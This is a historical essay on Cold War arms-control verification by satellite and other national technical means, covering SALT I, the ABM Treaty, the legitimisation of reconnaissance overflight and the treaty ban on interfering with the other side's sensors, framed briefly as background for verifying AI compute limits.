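# National technical means and the non-interference norm in Cold War arms control, and what they offer for verifying AI compute

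## What the treaties limited and how outsiders could check

National technical means of verification (NTM) are a state's own sensors, mainly satellites but also radars and listening stations, which it uses to check another state's compliance with an agreement without entering its territory. The phrase entered arms control treaties in May 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow that capped parts of their nuclear forces. No treaty defines it further. Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls it a polite way of saying "spy satellites", which neither government then discussed in public. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors and not to hide limited weapons from them. On-site inspections, in which one side's inspectors visit the other's facilities, became a regular part of US-Soviet missile treaties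 only from 1987. Researchers studying possible international limits on AI compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, have returned to this arrangement because rival states might again want to check on each other from a distance.

### Why limits needed checking

The weapons at issue were strategic missiles, which could reach one superpower from the other. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) was usually kept in a silo, a hardened shaft in the ground, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) in a tube in a submarine's hull. The silo or tube is called the launcher. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022), the Soviet Union built both kinds of missile quickly during the 1960s and overtook the United States in land-based ICBMs, while the United States worked on putting several independently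 aimed warheads (MIRVs) on one missile. The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity and begun to deploy missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Formal negotiations began in Helsinki in November 1969.

A state that keeps to a limit on missiles while its rival cheats puts itself at a disadvantage. Critics of arms control still raise this objection, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) counters that monitoring can give early warning of evasion. American officials thought the United States was at greater risk than the Soviet Union. In October 1969 Captain John Meceda, an Air Force officer following the preparations for the talks, reported that a ban on testing MIRVs would stop the United States but not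 the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests and the Soviets faced no such obstacle.

The obvious remedy was to send inspectors, but Moscow refused them. Soviet officials described inspection as licensed espionage, with some reason, since a foreigner who toured a missile base would learn things useful for attacking it. Secrecy also mattered more to the Soviet side. Moscow could learn much about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had few open sources on Soviet forces. In the early 1960s, secrecy had concealed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union possessed. The dispute over inspection had already narrowed one treaty. In early 1963, Moscow offered two or three inspections a year to police a full ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of that August left out underground tests and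 covered only those in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where verification could rely more on remote sensors. American Vela satellites watched for the flash of an explosion in the air or in space, and were in effect the first satellites that any state used to verify a treaty.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

The first SALT round, SALT I, produced one agreement on offensive missiles and one on defences against them. The offensive agreement, the *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting to build additional fixed land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. The text gives no total for either country. American estimates put the totals at 1,054 launchers for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, so Washington knew the size of the Soviet allowance mainly from its own intelligence.

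A protocol did set numbers for submarines. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62. Above a baseline of 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers, each new launcher had to replace an older one, either a land-based launcher of a type deployed before 1964 or a launcher on an older submarine. The United States could therefore add up to 54 launchers as replacements, and the Soviet Union up to 210. Each country had to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began its sea trials.

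The agreement did much less to limit what the missiles could do. Both sides kept the right to modernise them. Neither could convert a launcher for a light ICBM into one for a modern heavy ICBM, but the delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans settled for a unilateral statement that they would count as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the biggest light one then in service. A silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads, so a government could comply fully with the freeze and still multiply its warheads by fitting MIRVs. Nor did it limit launchers that moved by road or rail. The United States withdrew its proposal to ban them and declared instead that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement had a five-year term and expired in 1977.

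The companion *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the ABM Treaty, limited interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. The reasoning was that a country able to shield itself from retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and that its rival would respond by building more missiles. The Moscow Times (2026) describes the treaty as in effect legalising mutually assured destruction.

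The ABM Treaty prohibited missile defence of the whole national territory and allowed each side two local defences, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. An agreed statement, summarised by NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit), required the two areas to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. Each side could have up to 15 more launchers at test ranges. In 1974 a protocol cut the allowance to one area each, which halved the maximum to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, and the United States kept one around a missile field. The protocol came into force on 24 May 1976, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1977).

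The treaty restricted radars as closely as interceptors, because a missile defence cannot aim without radars and large ones take years to build. Around the capital, ABM radars had to fit inside six circles, each three kilometres across. A silo field could have two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, and eighteen smaller ones. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, and barred both sides from giving ordinary air-defence missiles the ability to counter strategic missiles. It had no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in 2002.

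### What the satellites and listening stations could see

By 1972, both countries had flown reconnaissance satellites for about a decade. The American satellites belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), whose existence was then secret. They are much better documented than the Soviet ones because NRO files have since been declassified. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* uses those files to reconstruct the NRO's part in SALT.

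The oldest system, CORONA, returned its first successful pictures in August 1960. The satellite exposed ordinary film and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule. Early satellites orbited for about a day, and interpreters in Washington might wait several more days for the processed film. CORONA covered large areas at low resolution, so an analyst could find a building, a submarine or a tank in its pictures but learn little about how it worked. GAMBIT, which first flew in 1963, took closer pictures of a few selected sites CORONA had found. These were about as sharp as the U-2 spy plane's, which was enough for analysts to estimate a missile's range or a bomber's payload.

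HEXAGON, first launched in June 1971, was meant to photograph areas as wide as CORONA's with GAMBIT's sharpness. It carried four film capsules and sent back about one a week. The Nixon administration had cancelled it in spring 1969 to save money, but reversed the decision after Roland Inlow, a CIA official, pointed out that the American SALT proposals all relied on wide-area photographs that only HEXAGON would provide.

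Film satellites photographed a given place only occasionally, so they were better at monitoring fixed silos than mobile vehicles. In 1969 the NRO estimated the cost of monitoring various treaty options. Its worst case required six HEXAGON flights a year instead of four, at an extra $96 million, because the satellites would have to search built-up areas for mobile ABM launchers twice every six months. The ABM Treaty then banned mobile ABM systems, and the NRO never flew six missions a year. It launched three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973 and two a year in 1974 and 1975. The Space Review infers that the satellites had improved enough that fewer flights were needed.

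Cameras could not record how a radar operated or how a missile performed in flight, so the United States intercepted signals. STRAWMAN satellites, and from March 1971 their successor JUMPSEAT, picked up the emissions of Soviet radars. RHYOLITE, first launched in June 1970, intercepted telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Ground stations around the Soviet periphery had been collecting telemetry for years, as had ships and aircraft stationed under the paths of returning test warheads. According to a contractor's report of November 1970 on ABM monitoring, photographs would give the first sign of more launch sites, and signals would give the first sign of better equipment. That division holds for the whole system.

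### Trusting an absence

In 1968 American analysts had enough confidence in these sources to state flatly in an intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. According to a CIA history written in 1973, they were certain because they believed that CORONA would have photographed any complex that existed.

That inference holds only if the satellites cover all the ground where a complex might stand and the complex stays put long enough for them to see it. Suppose, for illustration, that each mission has an even chance of a cloudless view of a given site. If six missions fly during construction and the weather on each is independent, the chance that all six miss the site is one half to the sixth power, or under 2 percent. This calculation works for silos because they took a long time to build, but not for truck-mounted launchers, which can move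 before the next pass.

The 1968 judgement also concerned missile complexes and did not settle what the missiles in them carried. The most favourable testimony comes from interested parties, namely the CIA's own history and the agency's director, Richard Helms, who in 1972 called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT" at the opening of a classified display of CORONA equipment. The NRO, which ran the satellites, was more cautious. In February 1971 one of its officers complained of the "patent optimism" about verification in the studies under review, and added that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO. The NRO was worried about mobile ICBMs spread over a large area, MIRVs, and air-defence missiles that might hide an ABM programme. Confidence in satellite verification looks well founded for large fixed launchers, where SALT I put its main numerical limits.

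### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side does, and verification means judging from that evidence whether it complies. Governments monitor their rivals with or without a treaty. Major Harold Coyle, who followed SALT for the NRO, expected in 1972 that the United States would go on directing its intelligence collection at the threats it faced, "whether covered by treaty or not". To verify, a government also needs an agreed text to compare the evidence with, and it has to decide how much doubt it can accept.

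The dispute over the Soviet SA-5 missile shows that outsiders cannot always check what a treaty limits. By the late 1960s, American intelligence analysts had concluded that the SA-5 was an anti-aircraft weapon, but some in the US military still argued that the Soviet Union could upgrade it to intercept ballistic missiles. More photographs would not have settled the argument, because it was about what the missile might become. In a unilateral statement attached to the ABM Treaty, the United States tried to make the question more specific by listing the tests it would treat as giving an air-defence system an ABM role. One was a trial of the interceptor in conjunction with a missile's re-entry vehicle, which outsiders could use sensors to look for.

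Verification can also fail when monitoring has found no violation. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Inspections had already stopped by then. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the US State Department detected no Russian breakout, meaning a rapid move above the limits by a militarily significant amount, but said three years in a row that without inspections it could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit.

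### Later agreements and their present status

Most of the treaties that followed SALT I repeated its promise not to interfere with national technical means, but few remain in force. New START expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, Russian officials said they would keep to its central limits as long as the United States did, but this policy statement is not binding. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) was still not in force on its thirtieth anniversary in September 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). It needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of them. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and Russia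 withdrew its ratification in November 2023. Moscow justified the withdrawal as keeping parity with the United States, according to Rusten's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026).

The surviving treaty is the little-known Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. The two governments signed it in 1974 but brought it into force only in 1990. It renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before the term ends. In its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) treated the treaty as binding and repeated earlier concerns that Russia had conducted tests without the required notification. The latest term ended in December 2025. Neither government is known to have given notice, so the treaty should now run to December 2030, though neither seems to have announced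 the renewal.

In 2010 Krepon warned that if the Senate kept blocking new treaties, the ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would depend on this treaty and two others that Moscow might leave, the INF Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023. Of the agreements below, only the Threshold Test Ban Treaty is still in force between the United States and Russia.

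| Agreement | Signed | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons | In force since 1990; automatic renewal fell due in December 2025, no termination known |
| SALT II | 1979 | Strategic launchers, including those for MIRVed missiles | Never in force; the Senate never voted on it |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Elimination of ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Ended; United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 |
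| CFE Treaty | 1990 | Tanks, artillery and other conventional arms in Europe | Not operating; Russia withdrew in November 2023 and NATO members suspended it |
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 delivery systems per side | Expired December 2009, after entering into force in 1994 |
| CTBT | 1996 | All nuclear test explosions | Not in force; nine of 44 required ratifications missing |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side | Expired 5 February 2026 |

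## How satellite reconnaissance became an accepted practice, 1955–1978

In 1963, Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were calling the use of reconnaissance satellites espionage. No court or conference settled the question, but the practice gradually became accepted as both governments operated such satellites and the Soviet Union stopped objecting. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed treaties that relied on the satellites and put part of this acceptance in writing.

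### From Open Skies to Sputnik

The rule for aircraft was clear. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which 52 states signed, gave every state complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. The Soviet Union joined only in 1970 but took the principle very seriously. *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) connects this attitude with June 1941, when German aircraft devastated the Soviet air force after photographing their targets.

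President Eisenhower first tried to get Soviet consent to overflights. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, he proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the proposal as an espionage plot. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that Moscow had less to gain from the exchange because its agents had little trouble getting inside American institutions. Moscow also had military weaknesses to hide.

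The United States then went ahead without consent. The Air Force sent 516 balloons with cameras over the Soviet Union and recovered 54, 34 of them with useful photographs. The CIA's U-2 spy planes did much better. Soviet radar tracked them from the start and Moscow protested, but for several years neither its fighters nor its missiles could reach them. Eisenhower knew the flights were indefensible under the rule on airspace, and wanted none close to a four-power summit due in Paris in May 1960. He set a deadline of 25 April for one more mission, then extended it to 1 May because of bad weather. On that day a Soviet missile brought down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers.

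By then the Soviet Union had itself set a different precedent for space. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on 4 October 1957 and passed over the United States and many other countries without their permission, and the US government did not object. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting with Eisenhower that Sputnik had established "the international characteristic of orbital space". Those present agreed that the United States could learn far more from the free use of orbit than the Soviet Union could.

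Muszyński-Sulima probably overstates Sputnik's importance by treating it as the legal foundation for the mutual surveillance that followed. Sputnik carried a radio transmitter and no camera, so the lack of protest showed only that a satellite could pass over a foreign country, and did not settle what it could do while overhead.

Khrushchev seemed to go further at the Paris summit. Charles de Gaulle, tired of his complaints about the U-2, pointed out that Soviet satellites were crossing France without French permission. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about what flew over the Soviet Union "with a man in it", and Eisenhower jotted down "most interesting". According to a 1964 State Department memo quoted by Sislin and Caddell, Khrushchev also offered at the summit to let the United States take as many satellite pictures as it wanted. When CORONA returned its first photographs in August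 1960, Moscow did not protest.

### The Soviet case against satellites

In public, the Soviet Union was much less tolerant of satellite reconnaissance. In 1962 it submitted a draft declaration of principles for outer space to the United Nations. The draft described using satellites to collect intelligence over foreign states as "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space".

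In *Reconnaissance Satellites* (1967), the American lawyer Soraghan set out the legal arguments on both sides. Both governments professed the principle that states should use space for peaceful purposes. One argument Soviet jurists made was that reconnaissance was military and therefore not peaceful. American officials answered that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, and that the UN Charter forbade the threat or use of force but not military activity as such. Soraghan found both readings tenable but thought the American one stronger.

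The other, more original Soviet argument was that a state's sovereignty extended to its secrets, so collecting them was an intrusion wherever the observer was, and a satellite's altitude made no difference. Americans compared satellites to ships observing a coast from the high seas, a common practice in which the Soviet Union took part. They added that espionage broke almost every country's domestic law but not international law. Soraghan doubted that other states would ever accept the Soviet theory, because it covered anything a government chose to keep secret.

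Khrushchev also objected on strategic grounds, arguing that the location of a missile base was useful only to a state that intended to strike first and destroy the base before it could retaliate. He had a point, because American photographic satellites did collect information for targeting. Soraghan replied that a country under attack would also need to find the missiles its attacker had held back. The same photographs also showed how many weapons the other side had, so a government could avoid building a larger force than it needed. Arms control later depended on using satellite photographs to count weapons.

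President Kennedy approved the American response on 10 July 1962. As a National Reconnaissance Office paper summarises it, the government would maintain that international law and the UN Charter applied in space, and would avoid any position implying that reconnaissance there was illegitimate. It would also seek wider public acceptance of observation and photography from orbit. Officials were to avoid the term "reconnaissance satellites" in public, so they had to build support for the practice without saying that the United States engaged in it.

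### Why the objections faded

Khrushchev's private remarks did not match his diplomats' speeches. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that he had seen Soviet satellite photographs of airfields and factories, and that a country could always conceal what was essential. In May 1964 he told the journalist Drew Pearson that he would be delighted to exchange satellite photographs with President Johnson. He was trying to persuade the United States to stop flying aircraft over Cuba and use satellites instead.

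The public campaign ended between those two conversations. Sislin and Caddell date its last push to September 1963, when the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations amended a draft declaration to prohibit intelligence satellites. Soraghan found no later Soviet statement calling the satellites illegal. In December the Soviet Union voted for General Assembly Resolution 1962, a set of legal principles for space that does not mention reconnaissance.

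Moscow retreated carefully. Its 1962 and 1963 drafts on returning fallen spacecraft to their owners had expressly excluded reconnaissance satellites. The 1964 draft dropped that exclusion but required the return only of craft launched in accordance with the December resolution. Because that resolution required space activities to comply with international law, a Soviet lawyer could still argue that a spy satellite did not qualify.

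The obvious explanation for the change is that the Soviet Union now had satellites of its own. By the counts available to Soraghan, it launched three reconnaissance satellites in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. The dates fit, but Soraghan thought it just as possible that Moscow was clearing the way for other military uses of space. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's head of intelligence, suggested in 1964 that the Soviets might share the American interest in legitimate reconnaissance but still withhold recognition as a bargaining chip. Russian archives on the subject remain mostly closed, so it is hard to choose among these explanations.

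American officials had meanwhile concluded that satellite reconnaissance was accepted in fact, though not in law, which gave them most of what they wanted. In January 1964 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, reviewed other governments' reactions. Allies more or less knew about the American satellites and accepted them, and states outside the Soviet bloc treated them as a fact of life. Soviet comment mixed muted complaint with reluctant acceptance.

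The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 left that gap open. It made space free for all states to explore and use, but reserved only the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes. Several delegations wanted the restriction to cover all of space, and India proposed wording for this, but neither superpower would agree. Soraghan inferred that both wanted to avoid having to decide whether the military satellites they were already flying were peaceful. The treaty does not mention reconnaissance. Like the 1963 resolution, it requires space activities to follow international law, so each government could keep its old view of what the law was.

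### What Moscow had tacitly accepted

When the SALT negotiations began in November 1969, the two countries had tolerated each other's satellites for years without any agreement. This tacit acceptance had no defined scope. Khrushchev's private remarks had concerned photographs, but the United States also intercepted signals from orbit. In June 1970 it launched the first RHYOLITE, one of a new generation of signals satellites that orbited much higher than their predecessors.

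In October 1969 Captain Meceda of the NRO considered what would happen if either side could bring a treaty challenge whenever the other's satellites changed. He concluded that the first HEXAGON, a new camera satellite, would provoke one because it would carry four film capsules, while CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two. The Space Review describes a related difficulty that his superior, Colonel Lew Allen, had just found. To stop MIRV tests, American negotiators were considering a ban on releasing multiple objects in space, which would also have covered satellites that ejected several film capsules. Allen considered the features an outside observer might use to tell capsules from warheads, including weight, drag, propulsion and time of release. A warhead test could imitate almost any of them, so he could not define a verifiable ban that spared the satellites.

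No written agreement set out this tolerance, so neither government could check whether it covered a new satellite. The Americans decided to act as though they had a complete right to fly satellites over Soviet territory. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971) warned against reacting defensively to suspected Soviet interference, because doing so would suggest that the United States doubted that right.

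### Choosing the words

Some American officials had wanted to use the talks to acknowledge the satellites openly. In 1968 the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) pressed the government to admit the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, the official shorthand for its existence. According to an internal National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) account, the NRO, the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense defeated the proposal.

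In May 1969 NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, suggested a way round the problem. In a top-secret paper to the secretaries of state and defence and the heads of the CIA and ACDA, he proposed a new, openly acknowledged satellite system used only to check compliance with a treaty. Neither country would have to reveal anything about its secret satellites. If one of those satellites detected a violation, the open system would give the government a basis for raising it without exposing the real source. The administration did not take up the idea. It would have required new satellites to do work that existing ones already did, but it was the only proposal of the period that separated verification from the rest of intelligence.

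The State Department had a more modest plan that year. It would have lowered the classification of the "fact of" reconnaissance from top secret to secret and told the Soviets privately that "national means of verification" included satellites. American negotiators would then have assumed that neither side would impede the other's means of verification. Only this idea of non-interference entered the treaties. By tacit agreement, "national means" became "national technical means", and nobody defined the phrase.

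Gleason and Riesbeck, writing for the Aerospace Corporation in 2020, list the advantages of leaving "national technical means" undefined. The vagueness protected sources and methods and let each side adopt new technology without reopening the treaty. It might also have deterred cheating, since a government that did not know what its rival could see had to allow for being seen.

In informal conversations in late 1970, Soviet negotiators showed what a National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) debriefing called a "desire to protect their own satellite capability". The American delegation came away with an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means. Around the same time, the French press reported interference with an American satellite. The NRO had no sign of this, but NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, asked the American delegation about it, and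 allies worried that the agreement might contain no specific ban on interference. The NRO's main response was to ask the CIA to caution officials against discussing the satellites openly.

By early 1972 the draft ABM Treaty obliged each party to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", but the delegations had never discussed which principles those were. After ten years of Soviet ambiguity on this point, the Americans wanted something firmer. They planned to read into the negotiating record an interpretive statement that the obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures". The Soviet delegation had agreed at working level not to reply, and the Americans could have presented its silence as consent.

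On 2 February, two days before the Vienna round ended, the Soviets changed their minds. If the Americans read out the statement, the Soviets would respond that the article was adequate as it stood and that states should use national means in accordance with international law. They would add that no clarification was needed if American practice was legal. The reply was hard to attack because it neither accused the United States of anything nor conceded that its satellites were lawful.

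The American agencies disagreed about what to do next. Major Harold Coyle recorded their positions in the National Reconnaissance Office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972):

| Agency | Position in March 1972 |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Obtain an agreed statement that current practices were legal; a unilateral one would do if the Soviets stayed silent |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | State formally for the record that current practices were legal |
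| ACDA, State Department and CIA | Make no formal statement; if the government made one anyway, apply it to both the ABM Treaty and the agreement on offensive missiles |

The military side had been pushing for formality in general. In *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense's office wanted both delegations to initial all the interpretations attached to the drafts. Others thought reading them out at a plenary session was enough.

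Coyle did not record why each agency held its view, but there were evident risks both in making a statement and in staying silent. He noted that without a statement, the Soviets might later be able to challenge American satellites or the American listening stations in third countries. A statement would prompt the Soviets to give their prepared answer, and the record would then show that the two sides had discussed the legality of current practice and failed to agree on it.

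The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May kept the sentence on international law as drafted. The assurance about current practices appeared elsewhere in the same article, where it provided that the ban on concealment would not require either side to change how it built or overhauled its weapons. The article contained no similar assurance for reconnaissance satellites.

### Official secrecy and its end

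American secrecy about the satellites began as a way to avoid provoking Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the U-2 affair had made a strong impression on Eisenhower and Kennedy. They feared that if the United States admitted what it was doing, Soviet leaders would feel compelled to go beyond protests and interfere with the satellites. Eisenhower was so cautious that he personally approved each use of GRAB, an early satellite that picked up Soviet radar signals.

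A decade later this reasoning had weakened somewhat, because Khrushchev had joked about exchanging photographs and Soviet negotiators were trying to protect their own satellites. The intelligence agencies still wanted to protect their sources and methods, but the government now also had to persuade Congress and the public that it could detect Soviet cheating, even though it could not describe its main means of doing so. In October 1971, seven months before the signing, officials from the Defense Department, the CIA, the State Department, NASA and other agencies met to work out how to discuss "national means of verification" during ratification.

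In 1972, the Nixon administration considered acknowledging the satellites to reassure the public, but Kissinger rejected the idea, according to the History News Network's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*. Three weeks after the SALT agreements were signed, members of Congress were openly discussing how the government would verify them. The United States Intelligence Board's *Security Guidance Concerning National Technical Means of Verification of SALT Agreements* (1972) reminded officials that protecting satellite sources and methods still mattered. It noted that, with one exception, the agreements and other official papers referred only to "national technical means of verification", without elaboration.

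President Carter ended the official silence in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center on 1 October 1978, when he acknowledged photographic reconnaissance by satellite and presented it as a means of monitoring arms control agreements. His administration was then negotiating SALT II, and the documents behind the decision show that officials made the admission chiefly to convince doubters that the United States could monitor Soviet compliance. By then the two governments had been relying on the satellites under treaty for six years.

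### What the treaties legitimised

Gleason and Riesbeck consider the ABM Treaty's ban on interference key to legitimizing satellite overflight. They reject the common view that Sputnik had already persuaded the Soviets that overflight was legitimate. They argue that the Soviet Union had never accepted that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive, and that some Soviet officials were still objecting to American spy satellites in the late 1970s. In their account, Moscow came to accept overflight through the treaty, as a way to verify compliance, and may never have accepted overflight for intelligence in general.

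Sislin and Caddell place the decisive change earlier. They write that by 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both had photographic satellites, knew about each other's, and made no significant protest. Both expected to gain more than they lost from free access to space, and as the only countries with such satellites, they could set the rule. On this view, the negotiators of 1972 put an existing bargain in writing.

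The evidence better supports this second view as a description of what the two governments did. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit for almost twelve years when the treaty was signed. In 1964, American officials judged that other governments accepted satellite reconnaissance in practice, although this was their own reading of Soviet intentions. The informal talks of late 1970 are stronger evidence, because the Soviets themselves sought protection for satellites, which suggests they no longer hoped to outlaw them.

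Gleason and Riesbeck have a stronger argument about the law. When the two sides merely tolerated each other's satellites, neither had a commitment to invoke if the other changed its mind, whereas the treaty contained a binding promise. But the promise covered only national technical means that a party operated in accordance with international law, and what international law allowed had been in dispute since 1962. Someone who believed that espionage from space was illegal could therefore accept the whole article without changing that view.

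Gleason and Riesbeck report that at least one Soviet lawyer, from the Academy of Sciences' Institute of State and Law, argued in 1979 that satellites could lawfully be used to monitor compliance with a treaty but not to collect other intelligence. This was a scholar's opinion, though from a state institute, and it would have been very difficult to apply. A wide-area photograph of a missile field might also show the airfield next to it, and the United States used the same satellites for both purposes. An outsider could have told the two uses apart only if each country had kept a separate satellite for verification, as Paine had proposed ten years earlier.

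## The verification clause and the ban on interference

Article XII of the ABM Treaty bans interference with the other side's sensors in a single sentence, but the scope of the ban depends on the paragraph before it. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles contains the same article, numbered V, with only the name of the agreement changed. Krepon cites it as Article XV, which must be a mistake, because the Interim Agreement has only eight articles. He was probably thinking of SALT II, the 1979 treaty whose verification clause is Article XV.

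### Reading the clause

Paragraph 1 requires each party to use the "national technical means of verification at its disposal" to provide assurance that both are complying with the treaty. This made watching the other side a duty, so Moscow could less easily go back to calling all satellite reconnaissance espionage.

"At its disposal" meant that each side used whatever it had. The phrase did not require either government to build better sensors, share what it saw, or help the other if the other had poor satellites. It also did not require the sensors to be on the owner's territory, which helped the United States because it had listening stations in third countries.

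The rest of the paragraph required the parties' use of these means to be "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The Soviet Union could therefore still shoot down a U-2 over its territory without breaking the treaty. A ship listening from the high seas met this condition. Whether satellites met it depended on whether espionage from space was legal, an old dispute that the negotiators had left unsettled.

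In paragraph 2, each party undertook not to interfere with the other's national technical means "operating in accordance with paragraph 1 of this Article". Those words applied paragraph 1's conditions to the ban, so it protected a sensor only if the owner used it lawfully and to verify this particular treaty. The clause does not mention war. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a study for the US Congress, interprets the second condition strictly, concluding that the SALT agreements gave some protection against peacetime attack to the systems that verified them, and none to satellites supporting armed forces in combat.

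Paragraph 3 forbids a state from deliberately concealing its own weapons, whereas paragraph 2 restricts what it may do to the other side's sensors.

### Which sensors the ban protected

The two governments left the means undefined so that they could protect their secrets and adopt new technology. An agreed statement attached to the ABM Treaty shows that they had more than satellites in mind. It banned phased-array radars whose mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. The exceptions were radars the treaty already allowed, radars that tracked objects in space, and radars "for use as national technical means of verification". A government could therefore defend a radar above the limit by describing it as a means of verification.

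In practice, both sides seem to have read the phrase very broadly. Breaking Defense's *US Missile Warning Sats Fair Game If No New START?* reports a 2019 talk in which Gleason said that neither country wanted to specify which satellites checked compliance, so both extended the ban to the other's "entire national space constellation".

Gleason and Riesbeck extend this reasoning to missile-warning satellites, which may count as national technical means because they detect the heat of test launches, and to GPS satellites, which may count because they also carry detectors for nuclear explosions. Even commercial communications satellites may count, because they relay data from stations that monitor nuclear testing. But this is an American account of a tacit practice, and nothing in the treaties confirms it.

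The vagueness made the ban broader, because a government tempted to jam a satellite could not rule out that the ban covered it. It also made the ban harder to invoke, because the owner could not easily prove that the ban applied without disclosing what the satellite did.

### The wording in later treaties

Later negotiators kept the 1972 wording on interference almost intact and mostly changed what surrounded it.

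| Agreement | Clause | Difference from Article XII of the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement (1972) | Article V | None except the agreement's name |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Article II | Same rules on use and interference, but no ban on concealment |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (1976) | Article IV | Also protects access to explosion sites and the supply of information; no ban on concealment |
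| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) | Article IV | Open to all states |
| New START (2010) | Article X | Drops the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment and extends that ban to test ranges |

SALT II, the INF Treaty, START I and the CFE Treaty also contained versions of the clause. Krepon, who reviewed each agreement, believed the CFE Treaty was the only non-nuclear agreement with it. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which reduced deployed strategic warheads, had no verification provisions and relied on those of START I.

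The *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976) made the largest change. It covered nuclear explosions for civilian purposes and gave the other side's personnel the right to attend the biggest ones and take measurements. The ban on interference therefore protected their access as well as remote sensors.

New START's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), protects national technical means "operating in accordance with this Article" rather than with "paragraph 1". This probably changed little, because the condition about international law is in the same article. After nearly forty years, the parties had still not defined "national technical means" or "interfere".

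### What counted as interference

Destroying a satellite plainly counted as interference. According to Breaking Defense, governments have generally assumed that jamming and dazzling count as well. Jamming overloads a receiver with strong radio signals, and dazzling temporarily blinds an optical sensor with intense light, such as a laser. The Office of Technology Assessment also describes spoofing, which feeds a satellite deceptive signals. Spoofing presumably counts too, since it can corrupt the owner's information without damaging the satellite.

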